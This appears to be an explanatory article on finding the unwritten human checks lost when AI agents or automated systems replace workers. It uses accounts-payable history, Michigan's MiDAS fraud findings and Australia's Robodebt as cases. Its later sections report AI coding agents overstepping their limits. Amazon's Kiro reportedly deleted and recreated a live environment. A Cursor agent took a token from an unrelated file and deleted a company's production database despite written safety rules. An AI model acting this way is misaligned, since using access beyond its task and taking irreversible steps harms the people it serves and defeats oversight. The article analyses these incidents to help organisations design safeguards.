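# How to Identify the Human Checks That an AI Agent Deployment Removed

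## What people check without being asked to

When an organisation hands a workflow to an AI agent, the people who did the work stop making judgements that nobody wrote down. A payments clerk whose job is to match invoices to purchase orders will sometimes hold an invoice that matches, because the amount is odd for that supplier or the covering email doesn't sound like the person who usually writes. Once an agent does the matching, that invoice may go through with the rest. Identifying removed human checks means finding these judgements, working out what each one protected against, and deciding whether anything needs to replace it.

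### A past-due invoice in 1979

*Office Procedure as Practical Action* (1983) draws on conversations that Lucy Suchman, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, taped in a large corporation's accounting office in the summer of 1979. The office had an orderly procedure for paying suppliers. Purchasing issued an order and sent accounting a copy. The receiving department marked off the goods as they arrived and sent accounting a copy of that record. When the invoice came, a clerk matched the three papers, checked price, quantity, sales tax and part numbers, and started the payment if nothing disagreed.

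An overdue invoice arrived for items 6 and 7 of an eight-item order. The original purchase order was missing. The receiving record showed that all eight items had come, but the paid file held invoices only for items 3 and 8, and the supplier said this was the last bill. The office seemed never to have paid for the other four items. The clerk and the supervisor searched old payments until the clerk noticed that the invoice for item 8 was a second page with no first page, and that the tax on item 8 did not come to the $117 shown. The missing page must have listed the other four items, so the office had already paid for them. The supervisor told the clerk to phone the supplier, promise payment for items 6 and 7, and ask for page one in return.

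The task here was to match an invoice, and the decision point was whether to pay or hold it. A decision point is a place in a workflow where a person could have let a case proceed, changed it, delayed it or stopped it. A check is the condition tested at a decision point, which had to hold before the work went on. Here, the condition was that the office owed the money and had not already paid it. The written steps covered that condition when the papers agreed. When they did not, the clerk and the supervisor had to judge whether the supplier's account of its billing was consistent, and no written step explained how to do this. That was an implicit judgement, a check that people made in practice but that no procedure, job description or system rule records.

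People can make several checks at one decision point. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, warns its members about false invoices and lists cues such as wording the usual contact would not use, blurred logos, and proof of new bank details that shows transactions a genuine business would normally black out. It then advises readers to consider whether those transactions are in keeping with a supplier of that size and type. This comes close to putting the question "would this supplier send this?" in writing, but the answer still depends on someone's unwritten knowledge of the supplier.

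A judgement like that can protect a great deal of money. In 2016 hackers stole Bangladesh Bank's credentials for payment transfers and sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York nearly three dozen requests to move its money. Four of them, worth about $81 million, went through. Fortune (2016) reported that a fifth, for $20 million, stalled because the hackers had written "fandation" for "foundation" and Deutsche Bank, which was routing the payment, asked what it meant. The receiving bank in Sri Lanka also had doubts. An official there told The Irish Times, in *Hacker's spelling mistake hampers billion dollar heist*, that the transaction "was too large for a country like us". The credentials were genuine, so a test of the credentials alone would have passed the fifth request too. Somebody stopped it because it didn't look like a normal payment, but that kind of judgement had not stopped the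 other four.

### Why process maps leave these judgements out

Process maps show what the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel calls "work as imagined", meaning people's stated and unstated assumptions about how work should be done. "Work as done" is what actually happens, on a given day or routinely. In *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?* (2017), Hollnagel attributes part of the gap to the fact that people usually write procedures away from the workplace, with partly outdated information and little chance to correct a plan that doesn't fit. He also thinks nobody could close the gap completely. A procedure assumes, for example, that the purchase order exists and the invoice has all its pages, and conditions vary too much for such assumptions to always hold.

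In Suchman's case, once the clerk and the supervisor had established that the claim was good, the office could pay as though the record were complete and fill in the papers afterwards. Suchman does not treat this as faking, since producing an orderly record was part of the job. But a later reader of that file would find something close to the official procedure and little trace of the search. An analyst who reconstructs old work from finished files will therefore miss searches like this one.

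Written procedures can also include checks that people skip. In *Sending bank and receiving bank should have stopped scam, says SME*, the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service describes an IT company whose standard practice was to phone a supplier on a reliable number whenever an email announced new bank details. A scammer intercepted an invoice and changed the details, and the company paid without phoning. An analyst working from the company's procedures would have listed a check that, at least that day, nobody made. Hollnagel and Clay-Williams recommend comparing work as imagined with work as done without insisting that one is right and the other wrong, which seems sensible for an inventory of checks too.

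Asking the clerk does not fully solve the problem, because much of what skilled people know is tacit knowledge, which they use in their work but cannot easily put into words. The term goes back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". His earlier paper *Tacit Knowing* (1962) explains why. People recognising a face attend to the whole and not to the separate features they rely on, so they cannot list those features. Polanyi's example is the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs, who hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking. Polanyi also cites an experiment in which people saw nonsense syllables, some of which came with an electric shock. They learned to expect the shock at the right syllables, but named the wrong ones when asked which they were.

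That last result should worry an interviewer more than silence would, because a clerk may confidently give a mistaken account of what makes an invoice look wrong. Polanyi thought tacit knowledge could be partly described. He wrote that studies of movement can identify some of the acts that make up a skill, though never all of them, and that a person who learns these fragments still has to discover how to combine them.

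A third explanation concerns the people who design the automation. In *Ironies of Automation*, which covers process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) argued that a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and inefficient will try to eliminate the operator, but will still leave that person every task the designer "cannot think how to automate". The operator is left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks". Nobody chose these tasks for their suitability to people, and few designers gave much thought to supporting them.

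One of the tasks left to people is watching the machine, and Bainbridge thought they were badly suited to it. The vigilance studies she cites found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a source where little happens for more than about half an hour. The watcher also loses the knowledge needed to watch usefully, because it develops only through use. Friedrichsen argues in *AI and the ironies of automation* that the same problem applies to people who supervise AI agents, because today's supervisors rely on skills they built by doing the job, and their successors will not have done it.

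The operators Bainbridge described stayed in the control room, so they might still make a judgement that the designer had overlooked. An accounts office that removes its clerks has no such fallback, and it cannot deliberately hand over a judgement that nobody has listed.

### What changes when the replacement is an AI agent

Older software followed rules that a programmer had set out in advance, including every exception, so tacit judgement was left to people. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) describes how this affected accounting clerks in the United States over roughly four decades. Software took over the filing and basic arithmetic, and the clerks kept the complex reconciliation and problem-solving. Their numbers fell by 32% while their wages rose by 39%. If that is right, the remaining clerks spend more of their day on judgement than their predecessors did, and an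 organisation that now replaces them loses more judgement per person.

*Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa, 2026) compares rule-based bots with AI agents. A bot might take an invoice from an email, extract the data and enter it in another system. If its rules don't cover a situation, it may have to stop or wait for a person. An agent takes in information from several sources, weighs options and acts, and nobody has to set the steps in advance. This difference matters for lost checks because when a bot stops, the unusual case goes to a person who can still judge it, whereas an agent may find a way to handle the case without anyone seeing it.

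The agent may well judge the case correctly. Autor and Thompson write that modern AI has "arguably overcome Polanyi's paradox", because it learns unstated rules from examples, much as people do, but that it can almost never explain this knowledge to people. An organisation therefore has to test its agent on cases, rather than read its instructions or ask it, to find out whether it can spot a false invoice as a clerk would.

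Companies already sell agents for this work. *Payouts.com launches AI agents for finance operations* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the company's agents, launched in July 2026, can read invoices, match them to purchase orders, take on new vendors, run tax and compliance checks and execute payouts. They can also ask for human input when a decision falls outside preset limits. *Keeping the human in the finance loop* (ITWeb, 2026), a press release from the consultancy Braintree, says that Microsoft's new agents can automate accounts payable from end to end and that finance leaders have to decide where to draw the line. Sellers have an interest in such descriptions, and neither launch is evidence of how well the agents spot a bad invoice. Still, Suchman's 1983 view that full automation of this work was "neither possible nor desirable" can no longer rest on the claim that it is impossible.

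It helps to ask, for each check, whether the agent has the information, the reason and the authority to make it. Suchman's clerk had information from a phone call with the supplier, a paper folder and the supervisor working beside her. An agent that receives only the invoice and the order record lacks all of that, however capable it is. A reason is something in the agent's instructions or goals that leads it to check. The clerk wanted the office to pay exactly what it owed. An agent told to clear matching invoices quickly has little cause to query one that matches.

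Authority covers what the agent may do when something seems wrong, such as holding the payment, calling the supplier, or offering to settle one bill in return for a copy of another. Too much authority is also a problem. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break* (2026) warns that an agent with access to email, procurement, accounting and payment systems can collapse decades of financial controls into a single identity. If a control depended on a second person looking at the case, giving both jobs to one agent removes that control, even if the agent does each job well.

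### Many human steps check nothing

There is a serious case against treating old human steps with this much respect, and its best-known statement also draws on accounts payable. *Reengineering Work* (Hammer, 1990) reports that Ford had more than 500 people paying suppliers in North America, while Mazda had five. After adjusting for Mazda's smaller size, Ford estimated that its department was five times too big. Its clerks spent most of their time on mismatches between order, receipt and invoice, so Ford eliminated the invoice. Purchasing entered each order in a database, a clerk on the loading dock accepted goods only if they matched an open order, and the computer compared three data items instead of 14 and prepared the cheque. Head count fell by 75% where Ford used the new process.

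Hammer argued that most of the judgement those clerks exercised was needed only because the documents didn't match, and that preventing the mismatches was better than preserving the skill of resolving them. He also didn't think a step was justified just because it was old. Many procedures "just happened", he wrote. For example, one insurer's regional offices kept sending reports that head office filed and never used. He advised asking what any manager's signature was for, and what would happen if the manager saw only requests above $500, or none at all.

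Hammer ran a consulting firm that sold this kind of redesign, and he gives no count of wrong payments before and after. His account also shows that some of the checking at Ford moved to other staff. Clerks on the dock now had to decide whether to accept a delivery, and purchasing staff had to make sure each order carried the right details for sending the cheque. Ford could cut accounts clerks partly because these people took over those decisions. An organisation that makes the same cuts without reassigning the decisions leaves out part of what Ford did.

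His main point still holds. People approve things without checking them, as the IT company did with its changed bank details, and they introduce mistakes of their own. Bainbridge noted that operators who have to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Some human steps catch nothing, and the discussion of testing covers the direct evidence for this. Each removed judgement should therefore be tested, and some will not be worth restoring.

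### The order of work

The work starts with post-mortems of past failures, such as the automated benefit-fraud decisions in Michigan and the welfare debts in Australia, because they suggest which checks tend to go missing. The organisation then records how people did the job, which is far easier before they leave than afterwards. Process mining, a set of methods for analysing event logs (system records of what happened to each case and when), helps to locate decision points. Logs rarely contain reasons, so the next step is to interview the people who did the work, using cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for drawing out cues and judgements that experts do not volunteer. A hazard analysis called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) helps to establish what harm each decision guarded against, including decisions that nobody remembered to mention. The organisation then compiles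 an inventory of the removed decision points, with what each one checked, the evidence for it and what, if anything, now performs that check. It then runs tests, such as a shadow run, in which the agent handles real cases without being able to act and the organisation compares its decisions with people's. After these steps, the organisation can decide whether to give each check to the agent, a fixed rule or a person, or to drop it.

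## Checks lost when benefit fraud and debt decisions were automated

A post-mortem, a written investigation of a failure, usually explains why particular decisions were wrong. Each of those reasons can be rewritten as a check that somebody should have made. Two welfare systems are unusually good sources for this because public bodies later reviewed the decisions and published their findings. In Michigan, a computer program helped to accuse about 50,000 unemployed people of fraud between 2013 and 2015. In Australia, a scheme known as Robodebt demanded money from welfare recipients based on averaged income. Both systems followed fixed rules, and neither was an AI agent.

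### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to identify fraud and impose penalties. The agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final count from a review of its own decisions, which covered 62,784 cases and left out 4,955 that had gone through appeals. MiDAS alone had decided 40,195 of the reviewed cases, and the agency reversed 85% of those fraud findings. MiDAS had flagged the other 22,589 cases and passed them to investigators, and the agency reversed 44% of those.

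The agency did not assign cases to investigators at random, so the difference in error rates does not show that investigators cut the rate by half. *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (January 2017) describes the cases with staff involvement as ones that also included contact with the claimant. Perhaps those claimants were easier to reach or had more to say in their own defense. Their files might then have held better evidence from the start, and fewer findings would have been overturned on review even if the investigators had approved every case they were given.

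The comparison may also be unfair to the investigators. The review covered only cases that ended in a fraud penalty, so it left out anyone an investigator had cleared. If investigators had cleared another 20,000 people, none of them would be among the 22,589, and the 44% figure would leave out most of the good the investigators did. An organisation that wants to measure the value of human review has to randomly assign similar cases to the two processes.

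For the whole period, 85% is the figure to use, because it covers all 40,195 computer-only cases. The 93% figure that still circulates covers only the first batch of those cases, in which the agency reversed 20,965 of 22,427 findings. If the total includes the whole first batch, the agency reversed about 13,200 of the remaining 17,768, or 74%. It did not explain why the rate was lower for the later cases. The agency's overall totals also changed, from roughly 50,000 cases in May 2017, about 28,000 of them with staff involvement, to 62,784 in August, with 22,589 passed to an investigator.

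### Turning reasons for reversal into checks

Unlike an error rate, the reasons for the reversals help identify which check was missing. The agency published some of them in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017). By then it had reviewed 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement and reversed 6,872. You can turn a reason into a check by writing, as a condition, what would have had to be true for the original finding to stand.

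| Why the agency reversed the finding | Share of reversals | Condition that had to hold |
|---|---|---|
| It had averaged wages over a whole quarter | 72% (about 4,950 cases) | The claimant earned the wages in the weeks for which they claimed benefit |
| It reached the claimant and learned something new | 15% (about 1,030) | The claimant has had a real chance to explain |
| It already held information that had arrived after the decision | 7.5% (about 515) | Someone reads late evidence and reopens the case if it matters |
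| It found no overpayment | 5% (about 345) | The agency paid the claimant more than it owed |

The remaining 0.5% were cases that the state's hearing system had sent back for reconsideration. This shows who returned the cases but not what was wrong with them, so someone would have to read the files to identify any human check.

The conditions need to be this specific. "Check the claimant's wages" would be useless, because the agency had wage figures and used them. The condition about weeks shows that the decision needed weekly pay records, which the agency said employers were often reluctant to supply. During the review, the agency reversed the finding unless an employer produced a weekly breakdown, so some of the people it cleared may have worked in weeks when they claimed not to. The review counted missing evidence in the claimant's favour, whereas the original process had counted it against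 the claimant. An inventory of checks should also record how a process treats missing evidence.

The final review points to another condition, intent, which is missing from the interim list. The agency reported that in most of the reversals, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The arithmetic in those cases was right, but the check for intent was missing. Wage and payment records don't show intent, so somebody has to find out what the claimant understood, usually by asking.

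This doesn't fit well with the interim list, where averaged wages rank far above everything else. The interim figures cover only some of the cases that involved staff, and the agency didn't reconcile them with its later remark. Both conditions still belong in the inventory, because the disagreement affects only how much weight each one deserves.

Staff had been involved in all 6,872 reversed cases in the interim review, yet nearly three-quarters of the reversals resulted from averaged wages. Averaging was the agency's own practice until the US Department of Labor disallowed it, so an employee who followed the practice would have repeated the error. A process map showing that an investigator reviews the case would have looked reassuring, but that review did not protect against this error. Since August 2015 trained staff have decided every fraud case, and Michigan later banned fraud findings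 without human review. Whether these changes restore the missing checks depends on what the staff test.

The table shows what the decisions needed, but it does not establish that Michigan's staff made these checks before MiDAS, because the agency compared the computer's findings with a later review and not with earlier practice. Each condition is a candidate for the inventory until there is evidence of what people used to do. An organisation with no published review can produce its own reasons by re-deciding a sample of closed cases.

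Reasons for reversal also come only from cases in which people were penalised. The review excludes fraud that MiDAS missed, so reviewing them identifies checks that protect people from wrongful accusation but not those that catch offenders. Complaints to an accounts department have a similar bias, since a supplier who gets paid twice has less reason to call than one who doesn't get paid.

### What Australia's compliance officers did

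Before Australia's Department of Human Services automated debt decisions, it compared the income that benefit recipients had declared with what their employers had told the tax office. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, states that the comparison found roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year. The department ranked them by risk and gave about 20,000 to compliance officers.

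An officer contacted the recipient if necessary and, where an overpayment seemed possible, sent a legal notice requiring payslips or similar proof. If that didn't settle the matter, the officer used statutory powers to get fortnightly payroll records from the employer. The officer then entered those figures into a debt calculator. Guidelines allowed officers to spread annual income evenly across the period only after trying "every possible means of obtaining the actual income information". Before adding a 10% penalty, an officer had to be satisfied that the person had refused or failed to provide information, or had knowingly or recklessly failed to declare income, without a reasonable excuse.

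Robodebt began with pilots in 2015 and went fully online in September 2016. The department planned 866,857 reviews over three financial years, which would have taken its officers more than 43 years at their old pace. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, described five ways the scheme differed from earlier practice. Each removed something that officers had checked or made possible.

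- **Tax data became the main source.** The department could now raise a debt from an employer's figure that neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed. Officers had asked for more specific payment details when a discrepancy remained.
- **The burden of proof moved to the recipient.** Officers had read the file and gathered evidence to decide whether a debt existed. Recipients now had to disprove one, without any power to make an employer answer.
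- **Averaging became automatic** wherever the recipient did not supply other information that the department accepted. It had been a limited expedient, and recipients had often agreed that the result matched their real income. That agreement was a check in itself.
- **Most cases were to run entirely online.** The savings depended on keeping staff out of them, which also removed the conversation in which an officer might notice that somebody had misunderstood the question.
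- **The department went back several years** instead of reviewing each year as it came. Recent evidence is easier to find, and the department's own website had told people to keep payslips for only six months.

Limited staffing had also filtered cases. Officers had looked at only 20,000 of 300,000 discrepancies because looking at more cost too much. The department therefore pursued the cases most likely to be real debts, and the Commission thought those had probably yielded most of the money already. Automation lowered the cost and removed this filter, and Glenn warned that the later cases may have included more discrepancies that were not debts at all. No written procedure would have listed a tight staffing budget as a safeguard, so anyone handing a queue to an AI agent should find out which cases people never reached and whether there was a good reason to leave them alone.

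The department also dropped its most important check before it removed the people. In an interim process that began in July 2015, officers worked through 100,000 discrepancies by hand, but the new rules no longer had them ask employers for pay records to calculate a debt. If a recipient did not reply or gave an incomplete answer, the officer averaged the tax data. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the Commission's later finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" during the online phase. That finding is fair, but the officers of 2015 could make the same error with a person in charge of every case, much as Michigan's staff had.

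Testing the calculator would not have exposed the problem. *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, a paper by Meers, Durvasula and colleagues on the Ombudsman's staff, points out that the method of calculation stayed the same while the information going into it changed. Officers used to enter fortnightly payroll figures, but the new system would accept an average.

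### How averaging produced a debt

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the financial year, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13. She truthfully declares no income while on benefit. Her employer reports to the tax office that it paid her $26,000 and employed her for the whole year.

Suppose also, to keep the numbers simple, that the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100. The system divides $26,000 by 26 and assigns her $1,000 in every fortnight. On that income her benefit would have been $500 minus half of $900, which is $50. She received $500, so the system calculates an overpayment of $450 in each of 13 fortnights, or $5,850 in total. The 10% penalty brings the debt to $6,435, although she actually owes nothing.

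The correct debt for a fortnight is the benefit paid minus the benefit due on the income earned in that fortnight. Averaging replaces that income with the annual total divided by the number of fortnights. The two calculations give the same debt when earnings are steady, but people who move on and off benefits often have irregular earnings.

Averaging can also understate what a person owes. If, under the same invented rules, a man earns $2,000 in a single fortnight while on benefit, declares nothing and has no other income all year, the department has overpaid him $500. Averaging gives him an income of $77 a fortnight, which is below the threshold, so the system finds no debt. Glenn reported that averaging did favour some people. He also asked the department whether it had modelled how many debts would be too high and how many too low, and it had not.

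A woman whom Glenn calls Ms H had a real case much like the first one. The tax data suggested that she had worked for one business for the whole of 2010–11. In fact, she had left in November 2010, moved away and told Centrelink, the welfare office, that she had stopped working for the business. In 2016 the system averaged her 2010–11 pay over the whole year, and she received a debt notice for $5,874.53. She sent bank statements and an employment contract. A compliance officer reviewed the case and wrongly decided that she had worked for the business all year, and a debt collector demanded immediate payment. Ms H asked Centrelink to contact the employer and learned that this was now her responsibility.

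Her own file recorded that Centrelink had contacted the business in December 2010 and confirmed that she had left on 26 November. When somebody reassessed the case in January 2017, the debt fell to zero. The check is whether the agency's own records already explain the discrepancy. Software could do much of that work if it had access to the file and instructions to look. Access alone is not enough, because the officer who got the case wrong had it too.

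### People who did not reply

In 2015 the department tried the new approach on two groups, of 1,000 and 1,600 people. According to Glenn, about 70% of the cases ended in a debt, averaging $2,546, and only 2% of people appealed, less than the normal rate. Only 40% made contact after the first letter.

The low appeal rate is weak evidence of success, because people who never saw the letter or didn't understand the decision were unlikely to appeal. The pilot also couldn't show what would happen without staff, because it kept part of the old process. Staff handled the cases and took the calls, and in one stage they worked out the debt while the recipient was on the line. Glenn made a similar criticism of the interim process that followed, in which everyone who responded had spoken to an officer "capable of listening to explanations, making judgements" and guiding them. He thought the project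 team had failed to see how much this mattered.

The 40% should have been a warning. When a recipient failed to answer, officers used to write to the employer, but Robodebt averaged the recipient's income instead. Letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that people had stopped checking. They also left out the compliance team's telephone number, which the Commission found was a deliberate choice to push people online. The Commission concluded that the department could reasonably have expected most recipients to end up with averaged debts. By 27 January 2017, 76% of those in the online system, or 99,404 people, had averaged debts, according to department figures in the Commission's overview.

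Some people who responded still received debts. Glenn describes a casual security guard, Mr S, who went online and confirmed the tax office's annual income figure because it was correct. The system averaged that figure across fortnights and produced a debt of $3,777.43, which the department later cut to zero. An officer trying to establish his fortnightly income would have had to ask when he had worked, but online he was only asked to confirm the annual figure.

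About 20% of discrepancies led to no debt once the recipient had explained them, much the same as under the manual process. Glenn found this somewhat reassuring and objected to critics who called it an error rate. He was right that a request for an explanation isn't a mistaken debt, but only people who replied could be cleared this way, so the figure is no reason for reassurance about those who didn't. Nor can their cases be compared with the manual process, in which officers collected the evidence themselves.

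### Staff who objected

Some of the people who knew the old checks tried to warn their managers. Macdonald's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (2023) gives several examples. Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the department's compliance branch, had reservations in 2014 about a proposal that nobody had tested. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns in 2016 and emailed the head of the department in February 2017. According to The Canberra Times, Taylor told the Commission that officers had used averaging sparingly and had checked discrepancies, and that her warnings went unheeded. Her description of the old practice is almost a complete inventory entry, and the department could have obtained it by talking to her.

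The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended "genuine and receptive consultation with frontline staff" when the government's service agency designs and introduces new programs. It also called for better ways for staff to give feedback, a duty on managers to review and respond to it, and time in frontline jobs for senior executives. These recommendations are sensible, but consultation could only have helped if managers had been willing to act on what they heard. SBS reported that a later public service taskforce found a culture in which employees felt unable to raise risks. Neilson's *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement* (2026) reports that another compliance officer, Jeannie-Marie Blake, sued the Commonwealth in July 2026, alleging mistreatment after she objected to averaging. No court has ruled on her claims.

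A legal check failed as well. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, because entitlement depended on actual fortnightly income. Cabinet could still have stopped the scheme in 2015, but the proposal it received left out the legal warning and didn't mention averaging. The Commission found that the proposal also falsely stated that the way the government assessed income would not change. Officials had already sent the two responsible ministers a minute in February 2015 noting advice that the scheme would need a change in the law, and Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, signed the minute.

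In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reported on six people the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officials while they prepared the Cabinet submission. It made the same finding against Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, for intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

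The finding against Wilson affects how far to trust Glenn's report from that 2017 investigation. Glenn was satisfied that the debts were accurate, given the information the department had when it made each decision. The Royal Commission later concluded that the scheme's use of averaging was unlawful and produced inaccurate results. Officials had withheld from the Ombudsman relevant material about the legal advice, but Glenn's test of accuracy was also too weak, because the department had stopped collecting the information that would have proved many debts wrong. His account of the old manual process is still very useful for listing checks, because it rests on written guidelines and individual case files and agrees with what compliance officers later told the Commission.

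## Checks lost when an agent inherits a person's access or a role is cut

The agencies in Michigan and Australia lost checks by changing how they decided cases. A check can also disappear when an organisation keeps its procedure but lets an agent work under a person's login, or when it reassigns every listed task of a job and then cuts the job. Companies have published much less about these losses than public inquiries published about welfare debts, and they dispute some of what their employees told reporters.

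### Permissions that people had left unused

Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, track their spending with a tool called Cost Explorer. In mid-December 2025, it was down for about 13 hours in one mainland China region, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026). Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make some changes. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* repeats their claim that Kiro decided it needed to "delete and recreate the environment".

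According to The Decoder's summary, the newspaper's sources said AWS treated its AI tools, including Kiro, as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval before making changes, which AWS would normally require. A senior employee in the newspaper's article, quoted by The Stack, said the engineers had let the agent fix a problem "without intervention" and called the result "small but entirely foreseeable".

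Amazon blames "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", and says the same could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role (a named set of permissions) that allowed more than expected. Amazon also says no customers contacted it about the interruption and a second AWS outage described by the newspaper's sources never happened. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Stack noted that Amazon did not define a "peer" or explain whether the rule covers an agent's access.

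The two sides disagree about blame but give similar accounts of the missing check, and both say the permissions were too broad. Amazon has not confirmed that the engineers skipped a second approval, but its remedy suggests that nobody had to get one in this case.

Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand. But a permission only determines what somebody can do. An engineer might have an overly broad role for years without deleting a live system, because that is a drastic way to fix a small fault and the engineer would have to answer for the outage. Nobody records this restraint, since nothing happens when it works. An agent that takes over the role gets the permission but may not have the restraint, so the organisation has to check for it separately.

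Kiro was supposed to provide another check, since Amazon says it requests authorisation by default before taking any action. Amazon doesn't explain in its statement whether the engineer had switched this off or had approved the deletion. An inventory of checks should separate these possibilities, because an organisation can lock the setting, but that won't help if people approve whatever the agent proposes.

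### A password left in a file

Four months later, on 24 April 2026, an agent used access that nobody had meant to give it. It was doing a routine job for PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses, in staging, an area that developers use for testing. Jer Crane, the company's founder, identifies the agent in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* as the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

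The agent ran into a credential that didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It needed a token, which works like a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete the live database. The agent sent a single command, which deleted the database in nine seconds.

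PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules. The rule the agent later quoted forbade destructive commands in git, the software that tracks changes to code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a database volume isn't a git command, but a developer who understood why the rule existed would have applied it here too. Crane emphasizes the agent's written "confession", which said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The confession is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model asked to explain a mistake can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The command and the source of the token are much better evidence.

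In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind. Deletions through the API, the interface that lets programs send Railway commands, took effect at once, and automated scripts had long relied on this. A person had to write each script, so someone had usually decided what to delete before the command reached Railway. The agent wrote its own command without anyone having made that decision.

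Crane wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything. Railway's Abdelwahab replied that the company did offer tokens limited to one workspace or project, but admitted that the process for creating them didn't make the right choice obvious. Both could have a point, because Railway's narrower tokens limited where a token worked, but Crane also wanted limits on what it could do, so that a token for managing domains couldn't delete anything.

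They also gave different accounts of the damage, mainly because they wrote at different times. About 30 hours after the deletion, Crane believed his newest usable backup was three months old, and his customers had no booking records for the people arriving at their rental counters. Railway then recovered the data from separate disaster backups. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that the recovery took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive had been in touch with Crane. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API.

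To find this kind of loss before anything breaks, an organisation should list every credential the agent can reach, including those in files it can read, and everything each one permits. Where people had a permission but never used it, the organisation should ask why. They may have been expected to check with a colleague first, or they may not have known they had the permission. In the second case, only their ignorance kept the permission from being used, and an agent searching for a way to finish its task can quickly discover it.

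### Advice from an outdated wiki

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026. One lasted six hours and left shoppers unable to check out or see prices. The newspaper had seen two versions of a document prepared for a meeting about the incidents. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern going back to the third quarter of the previous year, but someone deleted that reference before the meeting.

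Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that AI-written code caused none of them. In that one incident, which Amazon doesn't identify, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon also says that the cause was "unrelated to AI", because its systems had allowed a user's mistake to have a broader impact than it should have. These statements are compatible if the wiki explains how the mistake began and the systems explain why it did so much damage. An inventory needs separate entries for the wiki and the systems, because limiting the damage would also help with mistakes that have other causes.

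The engineer still made the change, so a process map would have shown a person at the decision point. The missing check was whether the source was current. Someone who opens an old wiki page may notice the date of the last edit or a mention of a system that no longer exists, or remember that the team abandoned the page long ago. An agent's summary can leave all of this out, giving the engineer less reason to doubt the advice.

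Amazon hasn't published enough detail to establish that this is what happened, or that engineers used to catch such pages. Roytburg discusses the outages alongside Amazon's job cuts, which included roughly 14,000 corporate workers in October 2025 and 16,000 people in January 2026, but neither Roytburg nor Amazon offers evidence that the people who knew the wiki was out of date had been laid off. Amazon says it has updated its internal guidance. This may fix the outdated page the tool relied on, but somebody will still have to notice when other pages go out of date.

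Dave Treadwell, the Amazon senior vice president responsible for the site's infrastructure, then wrote to staff that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. He said the company would add "controlled friction" to changes affecting the most critical parts of the shopping site, according to internal documents that CNBC obtained and Roytburg quotes. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that these measures lasted 90 days and required engineers working on about 335 of the most important systems to get two reviews and document each change before deploying it.

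The Financial Times also reported a different rule, under which junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) records that Amazon denied this, and the company's own statement called reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools false. The denial is compatible with controlled friction if the two reviews applied to every change on the listed systems, whether or not AI was used. It would be wrong to cite Amazon as having confirmed that it required senior sign-off for AI-assisted work.

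Two reviews might not have caught the bad advice. A reviewer who reads only the proposed change may find nothing wrong with it, because the mistake is in the page it was based on. To catch the mistake, the reviewer would have to ask where the advice came from and know, or find out, whether that page was still accurate.

### Jobs cut on a mistaken count of the work

In June 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia put an AI voice bot on its customer enquiries line. iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles* describes a system that worked out what callers wanted and passed them to a specialist when necessary. In July the bank announced that it no longer needed 45 customer service jobs, but it reversed that decision in August.

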